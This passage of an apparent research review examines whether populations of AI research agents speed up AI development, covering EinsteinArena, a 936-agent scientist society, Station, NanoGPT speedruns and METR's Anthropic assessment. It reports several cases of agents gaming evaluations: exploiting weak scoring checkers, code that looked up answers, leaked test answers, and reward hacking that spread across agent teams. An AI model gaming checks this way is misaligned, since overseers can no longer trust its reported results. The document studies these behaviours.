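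More thinking can also make some experiments unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn had an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning while its experiments ran. Its compute multiplier rose 1.38-fold, though this gain was not statistically significant, and its total costs rose by 53%. A full run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, of which at most $100 was for chip time, so the agents cost more than the experiments. Extra thinking may be a better investment for larger experiments, since even a great deal of it would cost little compared with a single experiment costing $2 million.

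The test leaves out important parts of frontier research. Its problems had clear scores and quick feedback, and none needed more than one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell by about half, although four problems were too few for statistical significance. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while the AI model Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

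None of the 540 AI solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. Most adjusted or combined known methods. The same was true of the human experts' solutions, so the lack of new components may reflect the limits of 40 hours of work on one chip more than a weakness specific to AI.

The models also didn't have to decide which problems were worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing this by asking models to judge pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

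These gaps may help explain why Opus 5.5 has not transformed Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the model is still far from able to replace the company's researchers. Anthropic's internal measures also do not show that AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

### Estimates from autumn 2026

In the paper METR's note described, Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly improvements in AI would have to speed up research for progress to keep accelerating on its own. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 4.5 points when the efficiency of AI methods doubles. Those 4.5 points would have to at least double research effort, so each point has to add about 15%.

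The recent productivity gain is estimated at no more than about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported becoming about four times as productive over roughly that period. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about 12 times as productive. Engineers probably exaggerate their own gains, but the effect of each point also seems to be growing as models become more useful, so the estimate is better evidence about 2025 and early 2026 than about later models.

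It also leaves out the ability to choose better experiments, which Jaffe and Sherburn add. In their data, the compute multiplier doubles every 4.6 index points, almost exactly the rate that Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires. If AI directed all research, progress could then sustain itself as long as one index point was worth at least 23% more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues give a range of about 16% to 35% for that value.

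The conclusion changes if people keep a substantial role. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop would fail whenever experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Today's companies probably spend more than that on experiments. The weakest point of Jaffe and Sherburn's calculation is its assumption that results from single-chip problems apply to the largest laboratories.

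The same assumption affects their other calculation, which inserts their estimate into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. The share of simulations in which better research judgement alone makes progress accelerate then rises from 51% to 88%. They describe both results as naive extrapolations.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a more even result. In its model, an intelligence explosion requires that AI take over research tasks quickly enough and that the compute needed to run AI researchers fall quickly enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, and the second is the tighter constraint in 80%. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so 49% is too high if experiments are a serious bottleneck. Tadepalli also warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the historical data are too noisy.

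Better data on σ would resolve much of this disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either. Small changes would be hard to interpret because the predicted results are so similar. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling the number of researchers raises output 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if it is 2. A test with a thousand times as many agents on the same experimental compute would be far more informative, since the predicted gains are 2-fold and 266-fold respectively.

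## What populations of AI research agents have achieved by sharing results

Adding copies of an agent doesn't add compute, but each copy might use the available compute better if it can learn from all the others. In 2026 several teams came close to testing this by giving groups of AI agents a place to publish their results and read one another's. Most of the agents worked on problems where a test takes very little compute, so these experiments are better evidence about sharing than about compute shortages.

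### EinsteinArena

The AI company Together AI and researchers at Stanford University opened EinsteinArena on 19 March 2026. As Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, describe it, anyone can enter an agent to compete on difficult mathematical problems. The agents have different owners and run on different models. Each problem has three public parts:

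- a checker, which is a program that scores any proposed solution and that agents can download and run themselves
- a leaderboard with each agent's best score
- a forum where agents discuss methods and failures

Agents can also download the best solutions in full, so a rival can start from the leader's answer.

EinsteinArena is more like Cornwall than a company full of copies would be. Its checker serves the same purpose as the reporter's locked counter, and each score appears beside the name of the agent that achieved it. But *Lean's Engine Reporter* left out important details of each engine, while EinsteinArena publishes the whole design. An agent can also test a new idea on its own computer in moments, whereas an engineer had to wait for a mine to order an engine.

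As in Cornwall, the organisers had to guard against false results. Agents try hard to exploit any weakness in the scoring. The first checker for one problem could not tell a valid solution from a nearly valid one, so the organisers increased its precision to 80 digits. The platform discards submissions that do not beat an agent's own best score, so other agents learn about a failure only if someone describes it in the forum.

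By May 2026, agents had beaten the previous records on 11 of the 15 problems. Many of the gains were tiny. The largest, on a problem about prime numbers, is less impressive than it looks because people already knew much better solutions than the earlier AI record, which was partly why the organisers chose that problem.

### From 593 spheres to 604

The best-known result concerns the "kissing number", which is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, the answer is six. The answer in eleven dimensions is unknown, so mathematicians look for arrangements with as many spheres as possible. The record stood at 582 for about 40 years and rose to 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, then raised it to 593.

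EinsteinArena asked for 594. The checker moves every sphere into contact with the central one and then adds up the overlaps:

Score = sum, over all pairs of spheres, of max(0, 2 − distance between their centres)

Each sphere has a radius of 1, so two centres must be at least 2 apart. A pair whose centres are 1.99 apart adds 0.01 to the score, and a valid arrangement scores exactly 0. The agents got there as follows:

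1. An agent called CHRONOS made small improvements to early arrangements, which stayed far from valid.
2. The Gradient agent found a different type of arrangement, with a score of about 0.156. Several agents refined it but made little progress.
3. A third participant, alpha_omega_agents, submitted another new arrangement, which scored 0.0119.
4. CHRONOS, alpha_omega_agents and an agent called KawaiiCorgi refined this arrangement and cut its score by many orders of magnitude.
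5. KawaiiCorgi noticed that the official score was awkward to minimise and replaced it with a smoother one based on squared errors. The remaining error fell from about 10^−10 to 10^−50.
6. KawaiiCorgi then saw that the numbers describing the spheres' relative positions were nearly all close to whole numbers. It rounded them, and the overlaps disappeared.

Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend this result. The same methods reached 600 spheres fairly easily but went no further. An agent compared the arrangements for 594 to 600 spheres and found that they had 496 spheres in common. It kept those, searched a wider range of positions for the rest, and found room for 108 more, for a total of 604. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) announced the result on 13 April, less than four weeks after the platform opened. James Zou, one of the researchers, said in a talk that the agents had needed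 only a few days (AI Engineer, 2026).

### Whether sharing made the difference

The best evidence that sharing helped is that KawaiiCorgi started from the arrangement alpha_omega_agents had published and added its own method. Without that arrangement, KawaiiCorgi would have had to find one just as good before its method was useful.

Bianchi and colleagues also drew a family tree of the submissions. They compared 140 features of each arrangement and treated an earlier submission as its parent if the two were similar enough. They set the similarity threshold by hand, and submissions would look related even if two agents had found the same arrangement independently. The tree is therefore weaker evidence that agents built on each other's results than KawaiiCorgi's known use of a rival's work.

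Open competition produced only one of the eleven extra spheres. The other ten came after the organisers had agents continue working on the problem, and the account of that stage mostly describes one agent's analysis. That agent needed the 594-sphere solution and the rounding method, which others had published, but this is more like one researcher building on a good paper than many rivals improving a design together.

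Nobody ran the same agents without letting them share results, and AlphaEvolve's 593 is not a fair comparison because it came from an earlier system. Other AI systems have done well without EinsteinArena. SimpleTES later beat the platform's score on another of its problems, and *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) reports new lower bounds in nineteen dimensions from an autonomous research system. It is unclear how much people helped the agents on EinsteinArena, because agents can take part without disclosing who runs them.

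The effects of sharing and computing power are also hard to separate. In one problem, agents look for a function that maximises a certain ratio, and they approximate it with a large number of steps. The earlier record-holders used 50,000 steps. Together AI's agent used 100,000, several other agents refined the result, and an agent called ClaudeExplorer set the record with 400,000. Each agent built on public solutions, but the record also required a larger calculation.

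### A society of 936 agents

EinsteinArena's agents could measure their progress by a score, which most research lacks. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) had built *AgentRxiv*, a server where groups of agents could upload research reports and retrieve one another's. In November 2026, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors published a much larger experiment, *A Society of AI Scientists*.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. People provided hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and posted them with their code and data to a shared server. They also exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they created.

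The agents were unusually willing to report their own errors and negative results. According to Maier, 20 of the first laboratory's 62 agents issued corrections to their own claims before they published a study, often within hours. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis, and once negative results earned equal credit, agents cited them as often as positive ones. The agents could therefore learn from one another's failures, whereas Cleveland's ironmasters had little reason to publicise their own.

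Warnings spread quickly as well. One laboratory founded a journal with an agent as its editor. The editor read the code behind three submissions and found that in each case the code didn't do what the paper claimed. In one, the program that was supposed to check answers looked them up instead. Within two minutes of the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that the test answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

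Agents that read only a paper's text were much worse at reviewing it. They identified the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Another editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. The major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. The reviewers' objections were therefore worth testing, but not reliable enough to accept without a test.

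The agents also misinterpreted many null results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that there was no effect. This is a serious mistake in a shared archive, because other agents may abandon an idea that a larger experiment would have supported.

### Rigorous studies with few new ideas

Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' studies with similar preprints by humans from the same months. Two Gemini models scored the papers with authorship hidden.

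*Agents' average score minus the human average, on a 10-point scale*

| Quality | Difference |
|---|---|
| Claims that match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to repeat the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. Good organisation therefore seems to have mattered more than having many agents. The scores deserve some caution because both Gemini judges read only text, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups the researchers checked failed a simple test involving scrambled words.

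A second comparison, on continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones), found a much larger gap in novelty. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies with 166 papers accepted at leading conferences. Of the conference papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a way of measuring progress, compared with 20% of the agent studies. 76% of the conference papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11% of the agent studies.

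Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) emphasises this lack of new concepts. But the conferences had rejected many human papers and favour new methods, whereas the agents' studies had not been selected in this way. Preprints are a fairer comparison, and the gap in novelty between them and the agents' studies was small. The agents were probably less inventive than good human researchers, but the conference figures exaggerate the difference.

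The pattern of citations matters more for the comparison with collective invention. Cornwall's engines and Cleveland's furnaces improved through long chains of work, with each step building on the one before. The agents' citation chains were no longer than they would have been if the agents had chosen earlier papers at random. The agents could read everything, but there is no sign that they built long sequences of improvements.

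Twelve weeks may have been too short for long chains to form. The agents also lacked a measure like duty for choosing which result to build on. Agents on EinsteinArena had such a measure, and they improved one another's work several times in a row.

However, in controlled trials, Ahmad and colleagues found that agents able to see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. People had done the same in Derex and Boyd's medicine experiment.

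### Station

One way to reduce crowding is to let agents think independently before they see others' work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried this in Station, a simulated research community with six agents at a time. Three run on Gemini, two on Claude and one on GPT. Each agent acts once per "tick", the simulation's unit of time.

A new agent works alone for its first 20 ticks. It can read private notes from earlier agents in its own line, but nothing from the rest of the community. It then gains access to a forum, private mail and an archive of reviewed papers. It must leave after 150 ticks at the latest, and a successor can inherit its name and notes.

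Du and Chung also added two mechanisms to stop agents from giving up on hard questions. A supervisor agent keeps each research agent on its chosen direction for at least 60 ticks, and every 50 ticks each agent has to review its own work as an outside expert would.

Researchers tested Station on the main questions from three recent AI papers. They hid the papers' findings, turned off web access and counted how many the agents rediscovered.

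*Share of the original findings that agents rediscovered*

| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, with three different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a game-playing AI makes plans | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1% to 19.2% |
| Whether language models' outputs have a simple hidden structure | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4% to 37.0% |
| How a neural network remembers past inputs | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0% to 11.1% |
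| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4% to 20.6% |

All the systems had the same amount of time for experiments. The models may have seen some of the original papers during training, but the rival systems used models from the same three families, so this is unlikely to explain Station's lead.

The systems differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing. When Du and Chung removed the supervisor and the regular reviews, Station's result on the first question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, still three times the best rival's. The shared archive, the mix of models, the inherited notes or the period of isolation might explain the remaining lead, but Du and Chung did not remove these one at a time. Codex Multiagent-v2 also uses several agents, with one in charge of the others, so having a team was not enough to match Station's result.

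Even in Station, agents were poor at building on their own discoveries. They could often find where the game-playing AI stored its plans, for example, but seldom worked out how it used them. Du and Chung asked an author of the original paper to rate 24 research proposals that went beyond its findings. Three-quarters scored only 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details.

### Closer comparisons of teams and lone agents

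A few studies more directly compare teams of agents with single or less organised agents. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites an experiment with 16 agents, in which agents working in a network with lead researchers, review panels and reputations produced more novel and higher-quality findings than independent agents with the same budget. This comes closest to a test of agents with and without sharing, but the network also gave the agents roles and reviewers, which may have helped as much as sharing results did.

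*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compares a self-organising team of agents with a system called Autoresearch. According to a summary by Scripps AI Enablement, the team made seven improvements in 93 experiments on one task, while Autoresearch made none in 100. Since both ran about the same number of experiments, the team must have chosen or designed them better. But the seven improvements together changed the score by only about 0.5%, from 0.9777 to 0.9730.

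Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports Ord's main result that ten times as many agents achieve about as much as one agent using three to five times as many tokens. This corresponds to a λ, the measure of returns to parallel research, of about 0.5 to 0.7. A team of four agents used twice as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance, but could finish in half the time because they worked in parallel.

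This result is an early answer to the question behind Trammell's proposed test with NanoGPT. Ord had hoped that λ would be lower for AI agents. Clark takes the result to mean that large groups of agents, or swarms, could make an intelligence explosion more likely. However, the estimate measures returns to extra thinking, and in research that needs large training runs, the agents would also have to share a fixed supply of compute for experiments.

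### Why copies are not independent inventors

Much of the wasted work in large groups of agents is probably duplication, since agents with the same training tend to have the same ideas. Asaria and colleagues cite a study of 4,000 research ideas from AI models in which only about 200 (5%) were not duplicates. Later models may produce fewer duplicates. Duplicate ideas waste little effort if agents notice them early, but much more if each one leads to an experiment. A shared archive helps agents notice duplicates early because they can check what others have already tried.

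Errors that agents share are harder to remove. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, many agents used the same families of models and had the same blind spots, so agreement between them was weaker evidence than agreement between people who think differently.

Suppose each of five reviewers misses 30% of the mistakes in a paper. If they miss mistakes independently, only 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, of the mistakes get past all five. Now suppose the reviewers are copies of one model, with a shared blind spot that hides 20% of mistakes from all of them, and each copy independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each copy still misses 30% in total (20% + 12.5% of the remaining 80%), but slightly more than 20% of mistakes now get past all five, over eighty times as many as before. Adding more copies would not catch the mistakes in the blind spot, but a different model or a program that reruns the experiment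 might.

People share errors too. In 1838 G. H. Palmer concluded from the accepted theory of heat that no engine could do what Cornish engines were already doing. But the engineers who built them did not depend on that theory, and a measured result could prove it wrong. Copies of one model are more likely than people to share a mistaken assumption. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns against assuming that institutions designed for human scientists will work for agents that can reproduce one another's systematic errors.

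*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that cheating on programming tests can also spread among agents that share their work. However, a third of the agents in teams cheated before seeing any teammate's code, mostly because of one sentence in their instructions.

### The case against agent swarms

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will dramatically increase what AI can do. Ord's estimate gives this view some support. If it held for a million agents, they would achieve only as much as one agent working between 1,000 and 16,000 times as long. The duplicated ideas and short citation chains also suggest that adding agents will not by itself produce a steady supply of discoveries.

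One reply is that developers can make the agents more diverse. EinsteinArena and Station already combine different models. *No. 036* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track* (Torres, 2026) describes MoltJournal, a preprint server for AI agents that tries to choose each paper's reviewers from different model families. Asaria and colleagues give their agents different attitudes. "Mavericks" avoid what others have tried, "followers" extend promising results, and "skeptics" try to refute them.

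These measures are sensible, but Asaria and colleagues also note that agents start out alike even when they come from different model families. Telling two copies to disagree does not give them different knowledge. None of these projects has yet measured how much diversity improves its results.

Another reply is that swarms suit problems whose answers a computer can check. A checker rejects a false proof even if every agent accepts it. One success is also enough, so it matters less if most attempts fail.

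The most impressive examples are in mathematics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The agents proved that a smooth outside force can make a solution become infinite in a finite time. The proof took another 17 hours to formalise and check by computer.

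Nobody gave the same problem to a single agent, but Ord's estimate suggests how much time the swarm saved. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 agents work 100 times as fast as one, so one agent would have needed about a year. If λ is 0.7, they work about 630 times as fast, and one agent would have needed more than six years. These figures assume that Ord's result holds for far larger groups than he studied, and that one agent could have solved the problem at all. A hundredfold speedup would be valuable when time is short, despite the wasted work.

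Swarms also suit work that divides into separate parts. *No. 032* (Torres, 2026) summarises a study in which thousands of agents each analysed one part of a large dataset on how genes affect brain cells. The agents finished in minutes what the researchers estimated would have taken people months. In a blind comparison, experts preferred the swarm's interpretations to a single agent's.

Checking a result does not guarantee that anyone else can use it. When mathematicians received a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, they had to organise a project to make it understandable. Gusev and Bernal Neira had a similar problem with their own swarms, which worked on theory in five scientific fields. The agents produced papers and proofs within weeks, but the two researchers estimate that reviewing them all would take months. They have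 found no major scientific error in what they have checked.

Ideas in AI research take little effort to produce but a lot of compute to test, so a fast checker helps less. Asaria and colleagues ran a society of about 10,000 agents and asked it to improve language model training. A few hundred lead agents competed for limited compute by writing proposals. They submitted about 150 in total, and a panel of AI judges funded a few dozen. One small call attracted nearly 100 proposals because the agents could write them with almost no effort.

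One group of agents reported that growing a large model from a smaller trained one gave the same quality with about 30% less compute. The groups that tested this claim have reached different answers, so the person in charge has opened another round of funding to settle it. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with an unorganised swarm with the same compute.

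## Sharing and speed inside AI laboratories

The companies with the most research agents share results among their own staff and agents but tell outsiders little about how they build their models. Machine learning, the field these companies grew out of, used to be much more open.

### From open research to company secrets

In the 2010s, competing machine learning groups behaved much like the Cornish engineers. They posted papers online for anyone to read, often released their code, and tested their systems on the same benchmarks. A rival could see which method had done best and build on it. Researchers built their reputations on published results, so companies that wanted to hire them generally let them publish. In 2017 researchers at Google published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI based its GPT models on it.

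According to Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, the Transformer is one of a small number of methods that reshaped the field. Openness gave everyone access to the ideas behind such advances, but somebody still had to combine them. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. Many researchers already knew about attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, which lets a model relate distant parts of a text.

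Leading companies became much more secretive from about 2023. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method, and gave competition as one of its reasons. Bessen and Nuvolari's model does not explain this change very well, because its firms stop sharing once the new technique has replaced the old one, and in 2023 AI had replaced very little human work. The companies were mainly competing for the same customers, so a rival's better model could cost them sales at once.

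Other developers still publish a lot. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot release the weights of their models, so anyone can run and adapt them. But the weights do not show what data a developer used or which experiments failed. An engineer who bought a Cornish engine without talking to its builder would have lacked similar information about its development.

### A public table of training records

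The NanoGPT speedrun comes closest to Cornwall's practice. The researcher Keller Jordan runs this contest, in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to the contest's documentation on ecosyste.ms, everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a model with 124 million active parameters until its loss, a measure of its error in predicting web text it hasn't seen, falls to 3.28. Like *Lean's Engine Reporter*, the contest ranks entries by a single number, but it also publishes the full code behind each record.

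*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the times. The last column of the table uses an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour and excludes the time to set up a run.

*NanoGPT speedrun times*

| Date | Training time | Speedup since the start | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 | $12.00 |
| January 2025 | 214 seconds | 13 | $0.95 |
| October 2026, before Brunborg's entry | 39.9 seconds | 68 | $0.18 |
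| October 2026, Brunborg's entry | 6.7 seconds | 403 | $0.03 |

Between January 2025 and Brunborg's entry, contestants made about 75 successive improvements. Only four cut the time by more than 5%, and most cut it by less than 2%. Each contestant started from the previous record, and the Cornish engine improved the same way. But the 936 agents in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment showed no sign of building such long chains of improvements.

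*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of what each change saved during one period in 2025. The largest savings were:

- about 4 seconds from varying how much of the text the model looks at during training
- about 4 seconds from using batches of different sizes for different parts of the model
- about 3 seconds from lining up the training text with the beginnings of documents
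- about 3 seconds from faster code for calculating attention

Altogether, changes to the model and training method saved about 19 seconds, and better engineering saved about 9. Many of these improvements had appeared only in the contest's shared code. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that, over the contest as a whole, most of the gain came from doing less computation rather than running the same computation faster. The speedrun is therefore a fair example of algorithmic progress, though on a very small model.

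Brunborg's entry instead used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table of which words tend to follow each short sequence of words in 37 billion tokens of text. During training, the model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This cut the time by 83%, slightly more than all the improvements since January 2025 combined. But the contest rewards any method that reaches its fixed target, and this one may help larger models much less, since they can already memorize more of their training text.

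Each record in the speedrun also made the next test cheaper, so by October 2026 a contestant could run more than 60 tests for the original price of one. Companies that build the largest models benefit less from this effect, because their final training runs keep growing. The contest does not show how much sharing contributed, because nobody ran a second contest in which contestants kept their code secret.

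AI agents have also tried the speedrun. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 AI models on a version limited to the optimiser, the rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. The best model, Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in almost nine days. The second best closed 53.6%.

In a related experiment, Prime Intellect found that agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods but struggled to come up with new ideas. They needed new human records to keep improving. Some agents spent hours adjusting the same few settings. Later models may be more inventive, but these agents relied heavily on results that people had chosen to publish.

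### When sharing stays inside one company

Allen's puzzle about why rivals would share results doesn't arise when a company shares them only among its own agents, and the agents can report failures as freely as successes. If a company has 10,000 agents and one finds that a promising method doesn't work, the other 9,999 can avoid repeating the test.

Agents at one company cannot see the results that another company keeps secret. If five companies each run the same failed experiment in secret, the industry does the same work five times. Academic researchers and smaller developers also lose access to the results, as do the agents that learn from the work these groups publish.

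Faster research may strengthen the case for secrecy, especially for a company that has sped up more than its competitors. A company whose research moves twice as fast makes twice as much progress during a three-month lead. But if its rivals have sped up by the same amount, they should rediscover the secret in half the time, and the two effects roughly cancel.

Sharing within one company may also reduce variety, particularly if most of its agents are copies of one model. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) examined 37,802 research ideas from AI agents and found them more concentrated than the ideas in papers by humans. A company could counter this by assigning agents to different approaches, but it would have to keep agents on approaches that looked worse at first.

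### Has AI research become narrower?

Human researchers can also crowd into the same topics. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly attention was spread across keywords each year. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for nearly all uses.

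The coefficient stayed fairly flat until 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. Citations also became more concentrated. Of about 919,000 moves by researchers between subfields, 54% were into AI.

Lu and colleagues argue that a breakthrough can use up the variety of ideas that the next one depends on. They treat each noun that becomes established in abstracts as an idea and count how many are active. The number rose after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the Transformer, but each time it later fell below the level their fitted curve predicted, more steeply the second time. Researchers had concentrated on the winning approach, and fewer were developing alternatives.

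This is the pattern that Derex and Boyd found when groups copied an early leader, but the evidence here is much less direct. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that nouns are a poor proxy for ideas, because researchers can describe a new method in familiar words. AI also grew from about 40% of computer-science papers in 2017 to more than 55% in 2025, so keywords could have become more concentrated even if research within AI remained as varied as ever.

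The timing is also uncertain. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the words and technical terms in pairs of papers and finds that the variety of computer-science topics has fallen almost steadily. The decline began well before language models became popular in 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021, which fits a long-running trend better than a sudden change after the Transformer.

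Company secrecy cannot easily explain the narrowing, since the study covers only published work. Openness may even have helped everyone follow the same leader. Secretive companies could preserve some variety, like the separate pairs in Derex and Boyd's experiment, if they pursued different approaches, but the leading companies have all concentrated on large language models.

Who chooses the research may matter as much as who can see it. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 scientists, five of whom wrote far more papers than the rest. When the most prolific scientists also did the most reviewing, accepted papers clustered around their tastes. The simulation is simple and its settings were chosen by hand, so it only illustrates the risk. A company that let copies of one model choose all its experiments would give a single set of tastes even more influence.

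### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of this has prevented AI from improving faster. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

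Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. If the index had previously risen by 10 points a year, a 1.9-fold speedup would mean that it now rises by 19.

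*Recent pace of progress as a multiple of the earlier pace*

| Basis of the estimate | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Only the first explanation would weaken the main finding.

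Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump in early 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate. Including unreleased internal models makes that explanation much less plausible.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

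The early part of the acceleration may have had other causes. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with competitors or might have trained an unusually large model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's view that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research, not help from AI. METR agrees that other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. But METR's 80% estimate concerns the pace in autumn 2026, when Anthropic's researchers were using much better agents.

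Outsiders cannot check most of the case for that estimate. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," which is also a clear reason for a company to stop sharing its methods. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe their general subject. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

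Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August report said that AI had sped up research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version of that report to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

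### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' productivity by much more, because researchers are only one input. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more with a three-step calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

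1. **From overall progress to better methods.** Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute 5 points a year. If total progress doubles to 20 points and compute still contributes 5, better methods must contribute 15, three times as much as before. If compute used to contribute only a third of progress, methods would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.
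2. **From better methods to research labour.** Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so research output is the square root of labour × compute. To triple output with the same compute, labour has to increase ninefold. A range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes a range of 4 to 9.
3. **From starting the speedup to sustaining it.** Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the next improvements need still more work. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary increase in labour at roughly tenfold.

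A tenfold speedup here means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration". Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less. If λ were between 0.5 and 0.7, as Ord found for teams of agents, a company would need 27 to 100 times as many researchers to match the tenfold speedup.

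The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. The next table repeats the first two steps with different starting points, assuming that methods and training compute contributed equally to progress in the past.

| Overall progress | Improvement in methods | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
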